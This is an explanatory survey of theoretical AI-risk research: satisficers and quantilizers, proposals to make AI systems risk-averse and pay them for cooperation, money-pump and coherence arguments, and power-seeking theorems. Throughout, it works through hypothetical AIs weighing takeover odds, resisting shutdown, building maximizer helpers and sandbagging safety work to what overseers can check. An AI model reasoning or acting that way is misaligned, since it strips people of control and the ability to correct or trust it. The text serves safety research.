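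Armstrong's version has a different problem. Its behavior is undefined whenever several plans meet the target. He says it would be indifferent between a guaranteed 20 paperclips and a 90% chance of an unimaginably large number. Its choice then depends on the tie-breaker, and finding a safe one may be as hard as finding a safe utility function. One seemingly sensible addition is a rule that the agent's expected utility must never fall below the target again. Armstrong points out that the agent could comply by blinding itself or turning itself off once it had reached the target, since it would then receive no bad news. A satisficer might also build a maximizer as a helper, get its nine paperclips, and leave the helper running.

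### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that addresses extreme plans. Her abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), begins with an expected utility maximizer told to win money on the stock market. The maximizer ignores whether it causes a crash, because its utility function doesn't cover everything its operators care about. The harder an agent searches for plans that score well on an incomplete goal, the more likely it is to find one whose high score comes from something the operators would hate.

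Her alternative, the quantilizer, needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how often a competent human employee would take it in the agent's place. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks, it gets closer to choosing the best action that the employee might conceivably take. Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a definition in which actions tied at the threshold share the leftover probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

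This rule limits how much harm to expect, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let $P(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and let $C(a)$ be the harm it does, which is never negative. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ makes each surviving action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so $Q(a) \le P(a)/q$. If the average harm under the base distribution is $c$, then

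$$\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,C(a) \;=\; \frac{c}{q}$$

In a simple example, an agent has a million plans for supplying an office with paperclips, and a human employee would be equally likely to choose any of them. One plan would lead to catastrophe and also yields the most paperclips. A maximizer is certain to choose that plan. A quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ chooses at random from the best ten thousand plans, so the probability of catastrophe is one in ten thousand, which is $c/q$ for $c$ = one in a million. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe even if you can't be sure that any particular apple is good.

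The bound also covers Armstrong's trick of building a maximizer. If a human employee would do this once in a million cases, the quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand, however well the plan scores, whereas a satisficer has no such bound.

However, the guarantee is useful only if catastrophes are rare under the base distribution. If human employees caused a catastrophe 1% of the time, the bound for $q = 1\%$ would be 100%, which rules nothing out. A base distribution that spreads its probability evenly over everything the agent could do has a similar problem, since nothing ensures that catastrophes are rare under it. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate the expected error $c$ or decide what level of risk is acceptable. There is no long record of catastrophes from which to estimate a one-in-a-million rate.

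The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. An agent that makes ten thousand independent choices, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The designers could apply the rule once to a whole long-term policy, but then they need to know how often a human would follow each such policy, and a human would never follow most of them.

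The rule limits benefits in the same way it limits harm. If a human would think of a brilliant cancer treatment once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ proposes it at most once in ten million. Taylor proposes quantilizers for "limited optimization" in the paper's title. Anyone who wants results far beyond human performance has a reason to make $q$ smaller, which weakens the bound.

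### A sure share or a chance at everything

The shape of the utility function matters most when the agent isn't sure it would win. Suppose an AI is certain to get 1% of all available resources if it stays peaceful. It can instead attempt a takeover, which gets it everything with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It always chooses the option with the higher expected utility, and only the value it places on a share $s$ of the total varies.

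| Utility of a share $s$ | Attempts takeover if | Sure share that matches a 50% chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: $s$ | $p$ is above 1% | 50% |
| Square root: $\sqrt{s}$ | $p$ is above 10% | 25% |
| Rises to a cap at 1%, then flat | never | 0.5% |

The paperclip maximizer is in the first row as long as it can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate. It would accept a 98% chance of destruction for a 2% chance of the universe. The square-root agent also wants as much as it can get and would take over if it could do so safely, but it needs a chance of success ten times as high before it will gamble. An agent with a cap at 1% gains nothing from the other 99%, so it has no reason to gamble for it.

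All three agents maximize expected utility, and all three could care only about paperclips. How readily each would attempt a takeover depends on its utility curve, which the description of a generic goal-directed agent does not specify.

The last row is reassuring only because the peaceful share is certain. If the capped agent believes there is a 20% chance that people will take its share away, it has an 80% chance of getting what it wants peacefully, so it attempts takeover when its probability $p$ of getting the same thing by force is above 80%. If the AI expects people to shut it down even if it stays peaceful, its peaceful share is worth nothing, and all three agents, including the capped one, will attempt takeover at any odds above zero.

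### Proposals to make AI systems risk-averse

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill start from this last point in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They imagine an AI that ends up wanting paperclips, against its developers' intentions. If it openly starts making paperclips, the developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill propose to give it something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money more or less as it likes. They build on a 2025 proposal by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris for making deals with AI systems that scheme but are not yet very powerful.

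A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over would want more than half the universe. That is a ruinous price, it would put the AI in a good position to seize the rest, and the AI might reasonably doubt that anyone would pay it. So Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AI systems to have the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it avoids risk. This is the Riemann AI's curve with money in place of computing. Their main example uses $\alpha = 0.01$. Suppose that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning an arbitrarily large fortune, and that the AI trusts its developers to pay with a probability of only 51%. It needs an offer $x$ such that

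$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which works out at about $394 in total, or around 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year. If it trusted the developers with a probability of 90%, about $81 would be enough. With $\alpha$ ten thousand times smaller, the price at 51% trust rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for the labor of a superintelligence.

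Thornley and MacAskill accept that the AI's preferences look absurd, since it turns down a 50% chance of the universe for a 51% chance of $394, but they argue that the preferences are consistent. They chose this curve partly because it makes the AI's attitude to a gamble independent of how rich the AI already is, so the AI wouldn't take more risks as its savings grew. However, an AI can be too risk-averse. One with a much higher $\alpha$ would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

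Thornley and MacAskill also explain why training an AI to be cautious with money might change what it wants. Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips, values them linearly, knows that a dollar always buys the same number, and acts rationally. Then it must be risk-neutral about dollars. If training makes it risk-averse about dollars, at least one of those assumptions must no longer hold. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that the AI's final goal would change, because an AI that became irrational or misinformed about money would do badly in the rest of its training. The AI could still care only about paperclips but no longer value them linearly. They remark that it would still deserve the name "paperclip-maximizer", although it wouldn't fit Yudkowsky's linear definition.

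The arrangement depends on the AI thinking that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. A system that is almost certain of winning would rebel, and Thornley and MacAskill don't claim otherwise. They hope that less powerful systems, or the same system earlier in training, will be unsure enough to accept payment, and that people can pay them to reveal their real goals and do safety research before more powerful systems arrive.

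Critics could therefore object that the proposal only postpones the rebellion. A risk-neutral AI might rebel at a 2% chance of success, almost certainly fail, and give everyone a clear warning, whereas a risk-averse one waits until the odds are good. The value of the delay depends on how people use it and whether they can tell good safety research from bad, since an AI that works for pay has no reason to do better than its employers can check. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment until people can judge the work, and auditing parts of it in depth.

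Risk aversion could also make some AI systems more dangerous, because a risk-averse agent cares a great deal about avoiding very bad outcomes. Thornley and MacAskill describe a risk-averse agent that values only human welfare and might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of an even worse fate. They advise companies not to build AI systems that combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

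They are less worried about an AI that takes over to prevent what it considers a catastrophe. Suppose an AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and faces a 20% risk that someone will make 2,000 red ones. As before, rebelling has a 50% chance of success, and cooperating has a 51% chance of earning the payment. Rebelling would cut the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20%, but in about half of those cases the AI has its payment and can make some blue paperclips to compensate. The chance of a catastrophe with no compensation is therefore only 9.8%, so the AI still cooperates. This reasoning works if a little money helps when things go badly. If the AI expects to fight a rival for everything, and a small budget makes no difference to who wins, cooperation is no longer the safe choice and caution could lead the AI to seize power first.

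### Whether training can produce the right curve

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so its caution has to carry over from much smaller gambles. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, tested part of this in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). They wrote short first-person descriptions of an agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ and trained four open-weight language models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. One test question gives the model $70,000 and two options. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The second is worth far more on average, but the target agent takes the first because it is less likely to lose everything that way.

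The training made the models substantially more risk-averse, though unevenly. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, their best versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favorable gambles close to the point where the target agent would be indifferent. All four models also favored immediate rewards more than before. An earlier experiment by Kristina Zhang and colleagues, also with Thornley, found that caution learned at low stakes carried over partially to astronomically high ones. All these choices were hypothetical, and a model that is cautious with imaginary money might not be cautious when it has a real chance at power.

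Without such training, current models are much closer to risk-neutral than the proposal requires. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, it rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million, and for Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. A model with a 15% premium values a gamble worth $10 million on average the same as a certain $8.5 million, whereas the agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ would accept $70 in place of a 50% chance of $20 million.

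## Whether having goals makes an agent a maximizer

The definition of a generic goal-directed agent doesn't include a utility function. Many writers on AI risk have treated such an agent as a maximizer anyway, because of an argument that goes back to Omohundro. According to this argument, a capable agent wouldn't let others profit from inconsistencies in its preferences, and only an agent that acts as if it were maximizing expected utility is free of such inconsistencies. If that's right, the paperclip maximizer differs from other capable agents only in its utility function.

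### Four conditions and three swaps

The argument relies on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses among lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome a probability. If lottery $X$ yields outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected utility is

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)] = p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + \dots + p_n u(x_n)$$

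Under the theorem, there is a function $u$ whose expected value ranks all lotteries exactly as the agent does if and only if the agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, it likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$.
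- Independence: if it prefers $X$ to $Y$, it also prefers a 30% chance of $X$ to a 30% chance of $Y$ when the other 70% brings the same thing either way. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity: if it prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, then some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other gamble between them is worse.

A paperclip maximizer meets all four conditions, since it ranks lotteries by a single number. But the theorem doesn't show that violating a condition harms an agent. People argue for that with money pumps, which are series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leave it worse off for certain.

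Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay one unit of money for the swap. It starts with A and 30 units. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and one unit, then B for C and one unit, then A for B and one unit. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with A and 27 units. After ten rounds of these trades, it has A and no money.

This agent could protect itself by thinking ahead. Suppose the trader will make at most three offers and will leave as soon as the agent refuses one. If the agent accepts B, it will then pay for A and finish where it started, three units poorer. It can foresee this while it holds C. Since it prefers C to A, it refuses B and keeps C, having paid only one unit for something it wanted more than A.

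A convincing money pump therefore has to work against an agent that knows every offer in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson claims to have compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

### Thornley and Bales on money pumps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) rejects the claim, often made by writers on AI risk, that theorems show an agent must act like an expected-utility maximizer or risk a pointless loss. The theorems they cite don't mention losses, apply only to an agent's beliefs, or assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Money pumps do concern losses, but they rest on assumptions about how agents behave, and Thornley thinks one of these is probably false.

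Thornley challenges the assumption of completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might not prefer either. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

The standard money pump against gaps starts with an agent that has the egg and a dollar. It may swap both for the album, since it doesn't prefer either side of the trade, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer. Its preferences permit these swaps but don't require them. Thornley's agent follows a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album rather than take the egg alone. He proves that this policy never forces the agent to act against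 its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

From then on, such an agent chooses the album over the egg just as if it preferred the album, so one could object that it has filled the gap. But how it fills the gap depends on which item it had first, and no single ranking produces the choices it might make in both cases. An agent that starts with the egg may refuse to trade it for the album plus a dollar, though if it had started with the album, it might have refused the egg plus a dollar.

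This matters for AI risk because an AI might have a preferential gap between finishing a job and having people switch it off halfway. It could then let them switch it off even if resisting would take little effort. A paperclip maximizer can't have such a gap, because for any two outcomes, either one has a higher expected paperclip total or the totals are equal. Thornley claims only that money pumps give us little reason to expect advanced AI systems to lack preferential gaps, not that these systems will have them. He doesn't dispute that advanced agents will avoid pointless losses.

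Adam Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, does dispute that. Inconsistent preferences harm an agent only if somebody knows about them and can exploit them. On a company board, for example, Alice might rank three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is the pattern in the three-swap example. Companies run this way survive in fierce competition. Consistency also offers limited protection, since people can still threaten, deceive or outsmart an agent with consistent preferences. It is also hard to achieve, because calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world quickly becomes intractable. Developers could spend the same effort on making the system better at something else.

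Bales concedes that making AI systems more competent will probably also make them less exploitable. He expects this to bring them closer to being expected-utility maximizers, mostly in situations they often face or in which someone would try to exploit them. An AI might therefore look like a maximizer in most of its dealings with people but be inconsistent elsewhere. That may be enough consistency for the argument about existential risk, though the argument also requires the AI's utility function to be about the right sort of thing.

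### The twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the agent's next action. Then define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would in fact do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

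The agent scores 1 at every step, and any agent that behaves differently scores less. Even the agent exploited through the three swaps can count as a maximizer if, for instance, it wants C at one o'clock, B at two and A at three.

Shah's example is a robot that just twitches, such as a random number generator connected to some motors. It perfectly maximizes the function above, but it would do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. Lying still is what it does when unplugged, so it would continue to score 1. A robot whose goal was to maximize the amount of twitching in the world might twitch in the same way but fight anyone who tried to unplug it. It would also have a use for spare motors, power stations and more robots.

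So the theorem alone can't show that a capable agent will seek resources. Shah claims only this, and he explicitly sets aside the argument that people are likely to build goal-directed agents whatever the theorem implies.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his point and observes that every object in the universe maximizes some function of this kind. It argues that the useful question is when it helps to model something as a maximizer, and that anything for which this helps will seem goal-directed. This test does distinguish a good chess program from the twitching robot. We can predict what the program will do in positions nobody has seen before by assuming that it wants to win, whereas we can't write down the robot's utility function without already knowing everything the robot will do.

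Some machines act as if they had a goal but don't maximize anything. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that shoots a laser at whatever looks blue. An observer might conclude that it wants less blue in the world, but it would shoot uselessly at a blue hologram and leave the projector running. The post calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The robot only runs its program, though whoever built it may have had a goal, such as killing enemies in blue uniforms.

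Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that pressure to be coherent still pushes agents towards having goals. This seems plausible for an agent that already cares about something in the world. If it wants money and notices that it has been paying for circular swaps, it has a reason to stop. Training can have a similar effect. If developers score a system on what it has achieved by the end of a task, going round in circles lowers its score. But these explanations assume an agent that cares about results or a developer who rewards them, and neither follows from the theorem. The twitching robot has no such reason to stop, because twitching doesn't keep it from getting anything it wants.

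### Scoring what happens and scoring what the agent does

Shah's function is defined over histories, which are complete records of what the agent observes and does. A utility function can instead be defined over states of the world, such as how many paperclips exist at the end. This choice largely determines whether resources are useful to the agent.

Suppose a robot can spend its first step fetching a second battery or standing still, and then chooses between two actions at each of nine further steps. Each first step leads to $2^9 = 512$ complete histories, and the two groups don't overlap because a history includes the first step. If all 1,024 histories are scored at random, the best one is equally likely to begin either way, so the robot has no general reason to fetch the battery. The battery may let it reach new places, but that doesn't help if the highest score goes to a particular sequence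 of moves that starts with standing still.

Now suppose that only the room in which the robot ends up matters. It can reach four rooms without the second battery, and those four plus eight more with it. Calling these sets of rooms $S$ and $S'$,

$$\max_{s \in S'} u(s) \;\ge\; \max_{s \in S} u(s)$$

because everything in $S$ is also in $S'$. Fetching the battery never lowers the best score the robot can get. If the scores are random, the best of the twelve rooms is one of the eight distant ones two times out of three, and the robot needs the battery to reach it. Turner's theorems about power-seeking, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, likewise concern agents that get their rewards from states.

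Many reasonable goals depend on more than the final state of the world. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer counts how many seconds each paperclip lasts, so its utility depends on the whole history of the universe. Resources are useful to it because its own actions matter to it only through their effects on paperclips, and it doesn't care how a paperclip came to exist. By contrast, an agent that wants to keep its promises cares partly about its own actions.

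The paperclip story therefore assumes that an AI with a goal wants some outcome. This is easy to miss because people usually picture the same thing when they say that an AI has a goal. Most of the case for resource-seeking depends on this assumption.

### Several goals and rules the agent won't break

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but questions whether agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from what would help an agent achieve its goal to what many intelligent agents will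 probably do. That inference is much stronger for an agent with one goal than for an agent with several. An existential catastrophe would also require agents to want enough power to disempower everyone. Thorstad points out that far fewer people rob banks than like to be paid, and that very few want to rule the world.

Bostrom's original paperclip AI has paperclips as its "sole" goal, which is a stronger assumption than having a single utility function, since one function can combine many goals. Suppose an AI's utility is the number of paperclips minus a penalty $D$ if it disempowers humanity. It would give up many paperclips to avoid doing so, and in that sense it values people. But the earth has a mass of about $6 \times 10^{27}$ grams, so even a penalty of $10^{24}$ one-gram paperclips is small for an AI that could turn most of the planet into paperclips. Thorstad calls this sort of problem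 "rapid swamping". It can't happen if the total value of paperclips levels off below $D$. If their value is linear, preventing it requires a penalty larger than anything the AI could gain.

Thorstad's own case is reassuring because the goals that compete with money are about other people. An AI whose four goals were paperclips, staples, digits of pi and tidy offices would have no goal that stopped it from robbing a bank. The danger therefore depends on whether the agent has any goal that protects people, and how much weight it gives that goal. Thorstad thinks some misalignment is likely, since even an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but he argues that nobody has shown the misalignment will be severe enough to cause catastrophe. A paperclip maximizer gives people no weight by definition, but we can't infer how much weight an agent gives them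 just from the fact that it has goals.

An agent could also have a rule that it won't break. If it refuses to rob a bank for any sum, and also refuses any gamble that might end with it robbing one, its preferences violate continuity. It prefers $100 without a robbery to nothing, and nothing to a robbery, but it turns down any gamble between the $100 and the robbery, however small the risk of robbery. Continuity is the condition for which nobody has a proper money pump. Bales notes that an agent like this will give up a fixed amount to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which may look odd but isn't a certain loss. So the money-pump argument gives a capable agent no reason to drop its rule.

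Whether the rule makes the agent safer depends on whether it restricts the agent's own conduct or requires an outcome. A rule against robbing banks limits the agent's search for power by removing some plans, but the agent can still maximize over the rest, which might include paying someone else to do the robbing. If the agent instead gives absolute priority to there being no bank robberies, whoever commits them, its search for power can become worse than under the original goal, because more guards, cameras and control over potential robbers might always reduce the risk a little further.

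### Minds that don't maximize and minds that plan

*Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post, argues that the discussion starts from the wrong kind of mind. It grants that every agent may have a utility function that describes it, but says this function usually just encodes the agent's decision procedure and is no simpler than the agent. On this view, most possible minds have only the properties people select them for. Someone who searches for a mind that can run a paperclip factory will probably find one that runs it only well enough to pass the test. When that mind has nothing left to do, it might shut down or sit in an empty loop.

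A commenter on the post asked what "most" meant, since a claim about a random program depends on how one picks it. The author suggested picking programs with a probability that depends on their length and discarding those that fail some simple test. This allows for an exception the post itself raises, which is that simple utility maximizers might be among the smallest programs that pass, in which case a search would find them often. Another commenter objected that people will choose an AI to achieve things, not at random, and that programs chosen this way are more likely to seek resources.

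The reply most relevant to the generic agent came from a commenter who didn't think a utility function was necessary. The commenter argued that it is enough for a program to work backwards from an outcome to the steps that would bring it about. Such a program can find that getting power first would let it choose from far more outcomes, and many competent programs will probably plan backwards like this because it is so useful. The argument would apply to an agent with preferential gaps, or to a satisficer, which settles for a good enough plan, as long as the agent models possible futures and picks steps towards them.

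The author answered with the example of a chess program that searches for ways to reach a win. By the commenter's reasoning, it should resist being switched off, acquire more computers or drug its opponent. It does none of this, because it searches only over chess moves. Another participant replied that the program would still show instrumental convergence within chess, since it would often make moves that are useful for many different plans. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. The program seeks the chess equivalent of power, and it is harmless because it plans only about the chessboard. The author rightly adds that restricting a program's plans this way is much less reliable when the program has to deal with the real world.

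An agent can therefore resemble the paperclip maximizer without assigning a number to every outcome or always taking the best plan available. It must still choose its actions for their effects on the world, unlike the twitching robot. Unlike the chess program's plans, its plans must also cover the things that give an agent power over people, such as money, computers and the people who can switch it off. Many useful jobs would require both. An AI couldn't run a company for a year, for example, without planning around money and people. But the job doesn't determine whether the AI would still have a use for more power after the year ended, or how much it would care about anyone who stood in its way.

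## What can be proved about an agent whose goal is unknown

Power would help a paperclip maximizer if it led to more paperclips. We can't apply this test to an agent whose goal is unknown. Examples can't replace the test, because for every goal that gives an agent reason to seek power, someone can invent another that doesn't, such as wanting above all to be switched off. An argument about the generic agent therefore needs a claim about most goals and a definition of "most".

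The usual method is to draw the agent's goal at random. If we know nothing about what an agent wants, we have no reason to expect it to prefer any particular outcome to another, so we assign utilities at random in a way that treats every outcome alike. Then we ask what share of the agents drawn this way would, for example, avoid shutdown. We use the random draw to represent our ignorance, without assuming that developers choose goals at random.

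### Four outcomes

Suppose an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. Draw a utility for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties almost never happen. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best of the four. The agent prefers to stay on unless the best one happens to be shutdown, so

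$$P(\text{stay on}) = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

If staying on gives it $n$ outcomes to choose from, the probability is $n/(n+1)$, which is 99.9% for $n = 999$.

The result depends on the agent being able to choose later. If staying on led to one of the three outcomes at random, the agent would compare shutdown with the average of the three. With utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it would prefer shutdown half the time. The result also depends on how we divide up the future, since treating the three outcomes as one, "the robot carries on working", also gives one half. The count doesn't measure how much an agent would risk to stay on.

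### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues generalized this kind of count into theorems in 2021. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The environment has a finite number of states, and at each step the agent's action determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies an action for every state. An agent following the optimal policy collects the highest total reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient.

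Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the total that the optimal policy collects from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The expectation is an average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't affect, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. A state therefore gives an agent power to the extent that the agent could do well from there, on average, across the goals it might have.

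"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives the example of a small environment with a left room, a right room and a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. Rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent gets the same reward forever in the shutdown state, so that state's power is 1/2, the average of one draw. The right room has two spots and the agent can stay in either, so it gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. The left room also has two spots, but the agent can stay in only one and has to keep leaving the other. The power of the spot where it can stay is between those two values, about 7/12 for a very patient agent.

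However, these figures depend on the distribution. If every reward function in it rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a comparison that doesn't depend on a particular distribution.

### Swapping the rewards

If the four outcomes above have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1, with the 10 on shutdown, the agent shuts down. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the outcomes, and only 6 put the 10 on shutdown. In the other 18, again three quarters, the agent stays on. The same count holds for any four different numbers. Turner and colleagues call the set of all such reassignments the orbit of a reward function.

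The general proof pairs up members of the orbit. Suppose that, once we relabel the spots, the right-hand room offers everything the left-hand room does and more. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, then swapping the rewards of the left-hand spots with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right strictly better. The swap turns different left-favoring reward functions into different right-favoring ones, so at least as many members of the orbit favor right as favor left.

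One of the two main results applies this reasoning to an agent's next action. If the options that follow one action contain a relabeled copy of the options that follow another, then at least as many reassignments favor the first action as favor the second, at any discount rate. The result requires that the agent have no other way of reaching the states in question. For example, a robot crossing a room with a vase will tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the robot with strictly fewer options.

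The other result, which Turner and colleagues treat as their central theorem, covers agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent eventually settles into a state or a cycle of states. Given two sets of these endings, it tends to settle in the larger one, provided that the larger set contains a relabeled copy of the smaller. It follows that no single permanent state tends to beat all the other endings combined. Shutdown is a permanent state that cuts off every other ending, so most reward functions favor avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of different endings. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

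"Tends to" is weaker than it may sound, since it can hold even when most agents have no reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the four rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, as they might be for an agent with an easily satisfied goal. In one of the four possible assignments, shutdown gets the 0 and the agent strictly prefers to stay on. In the other three, the agent is indifferent because it can get a 1 either way. The theorem still holds because no assignment strictly favors shutdown.

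The results also depend on how patient the agent is. The theorem about the next action holds at any discount rate, but it allows for a tie, and an agent that cares only about its next step is equally likely to go left or right, whatever lies beyond the door. The theorem about endings covers only agents that care about their long-run average reward. It doesn't cover the route they take, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They assume that the agent follows an optimal policy and can see the whole state of its environment, although they expect their main conclusions to generalize. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

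### Agents that aren't optimal and agents with training

Nobody knows how to build an agent that acts optimally in the real world. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replace optimality with the much weaker condition that changing some parameter can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. One of their examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number redirects the rule from A to B, and five of the six settings lead to B. The rule meets the condition without planning or maximizing anything. A rule that always chooses A doesn't meet it, because no setting changes its choice.

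Turner and Tadepalli prove that most parameter settings lead a retargetable decision-maker to the larger set of outcomes, usually the one in which it stays on. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the share of settings leading to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. It also notes that useful training processes are often retargetable, presumably because developers want to use one process for many tasks.

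These results can therefore apply to an agent that doesn't choose its actions the way a paperclip maximizer does. But five settings out of six give a probability of 5/6 only if all six are equally likely, and a developer who always enters 1 will always get A.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take the agent's training into account. They consider every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that it learns one of these. They then prove that, in a new situation where the agent can choose whether to shut down, it is likely to avoid shutdown. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they require only that the learned reward function produce optimal behavior in the states the agent visited during training. The rewards for unvisited states can therefore vary freely, and the earlier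 counting argument applies to them.

This is a better model of a real AI system than one that picks the agent's goal completely at random, but it assumes that training teaches the agent nothing about places it hasn't been. A robot that has learned to obey stop commands on the ground floor might well obey them in the basement too.

### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are drawn at random, and asks how much follows from that. His agent, Sia, is superintelligent and rational. He draws a number for how much she wants each way the world might turn out. The draws are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.

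Like Thorstad, Gallow points out that an agent may not pursue something useful to it, because the pursuit could require giving up too much or could fail. He proves that in a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them would bring her money, technology or a longer life. This result matches the version of the four-outcome example in which staying on leads to a random outcome. Gallow finds three biases, all in more complicated decisions.

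The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action leads to outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and we draw Sia's desires from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then her expected utility for the action has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_n^2}$$

The standard deviation of an action's expected utility is $\sigma$ if its outcome is certain and $\sigma/2$ if it has four equally likely outcomes. The certain action is more likely to be much better or much worse than average, so when there are three or more actions, it is more often the best. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities that Sia chooses each of three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

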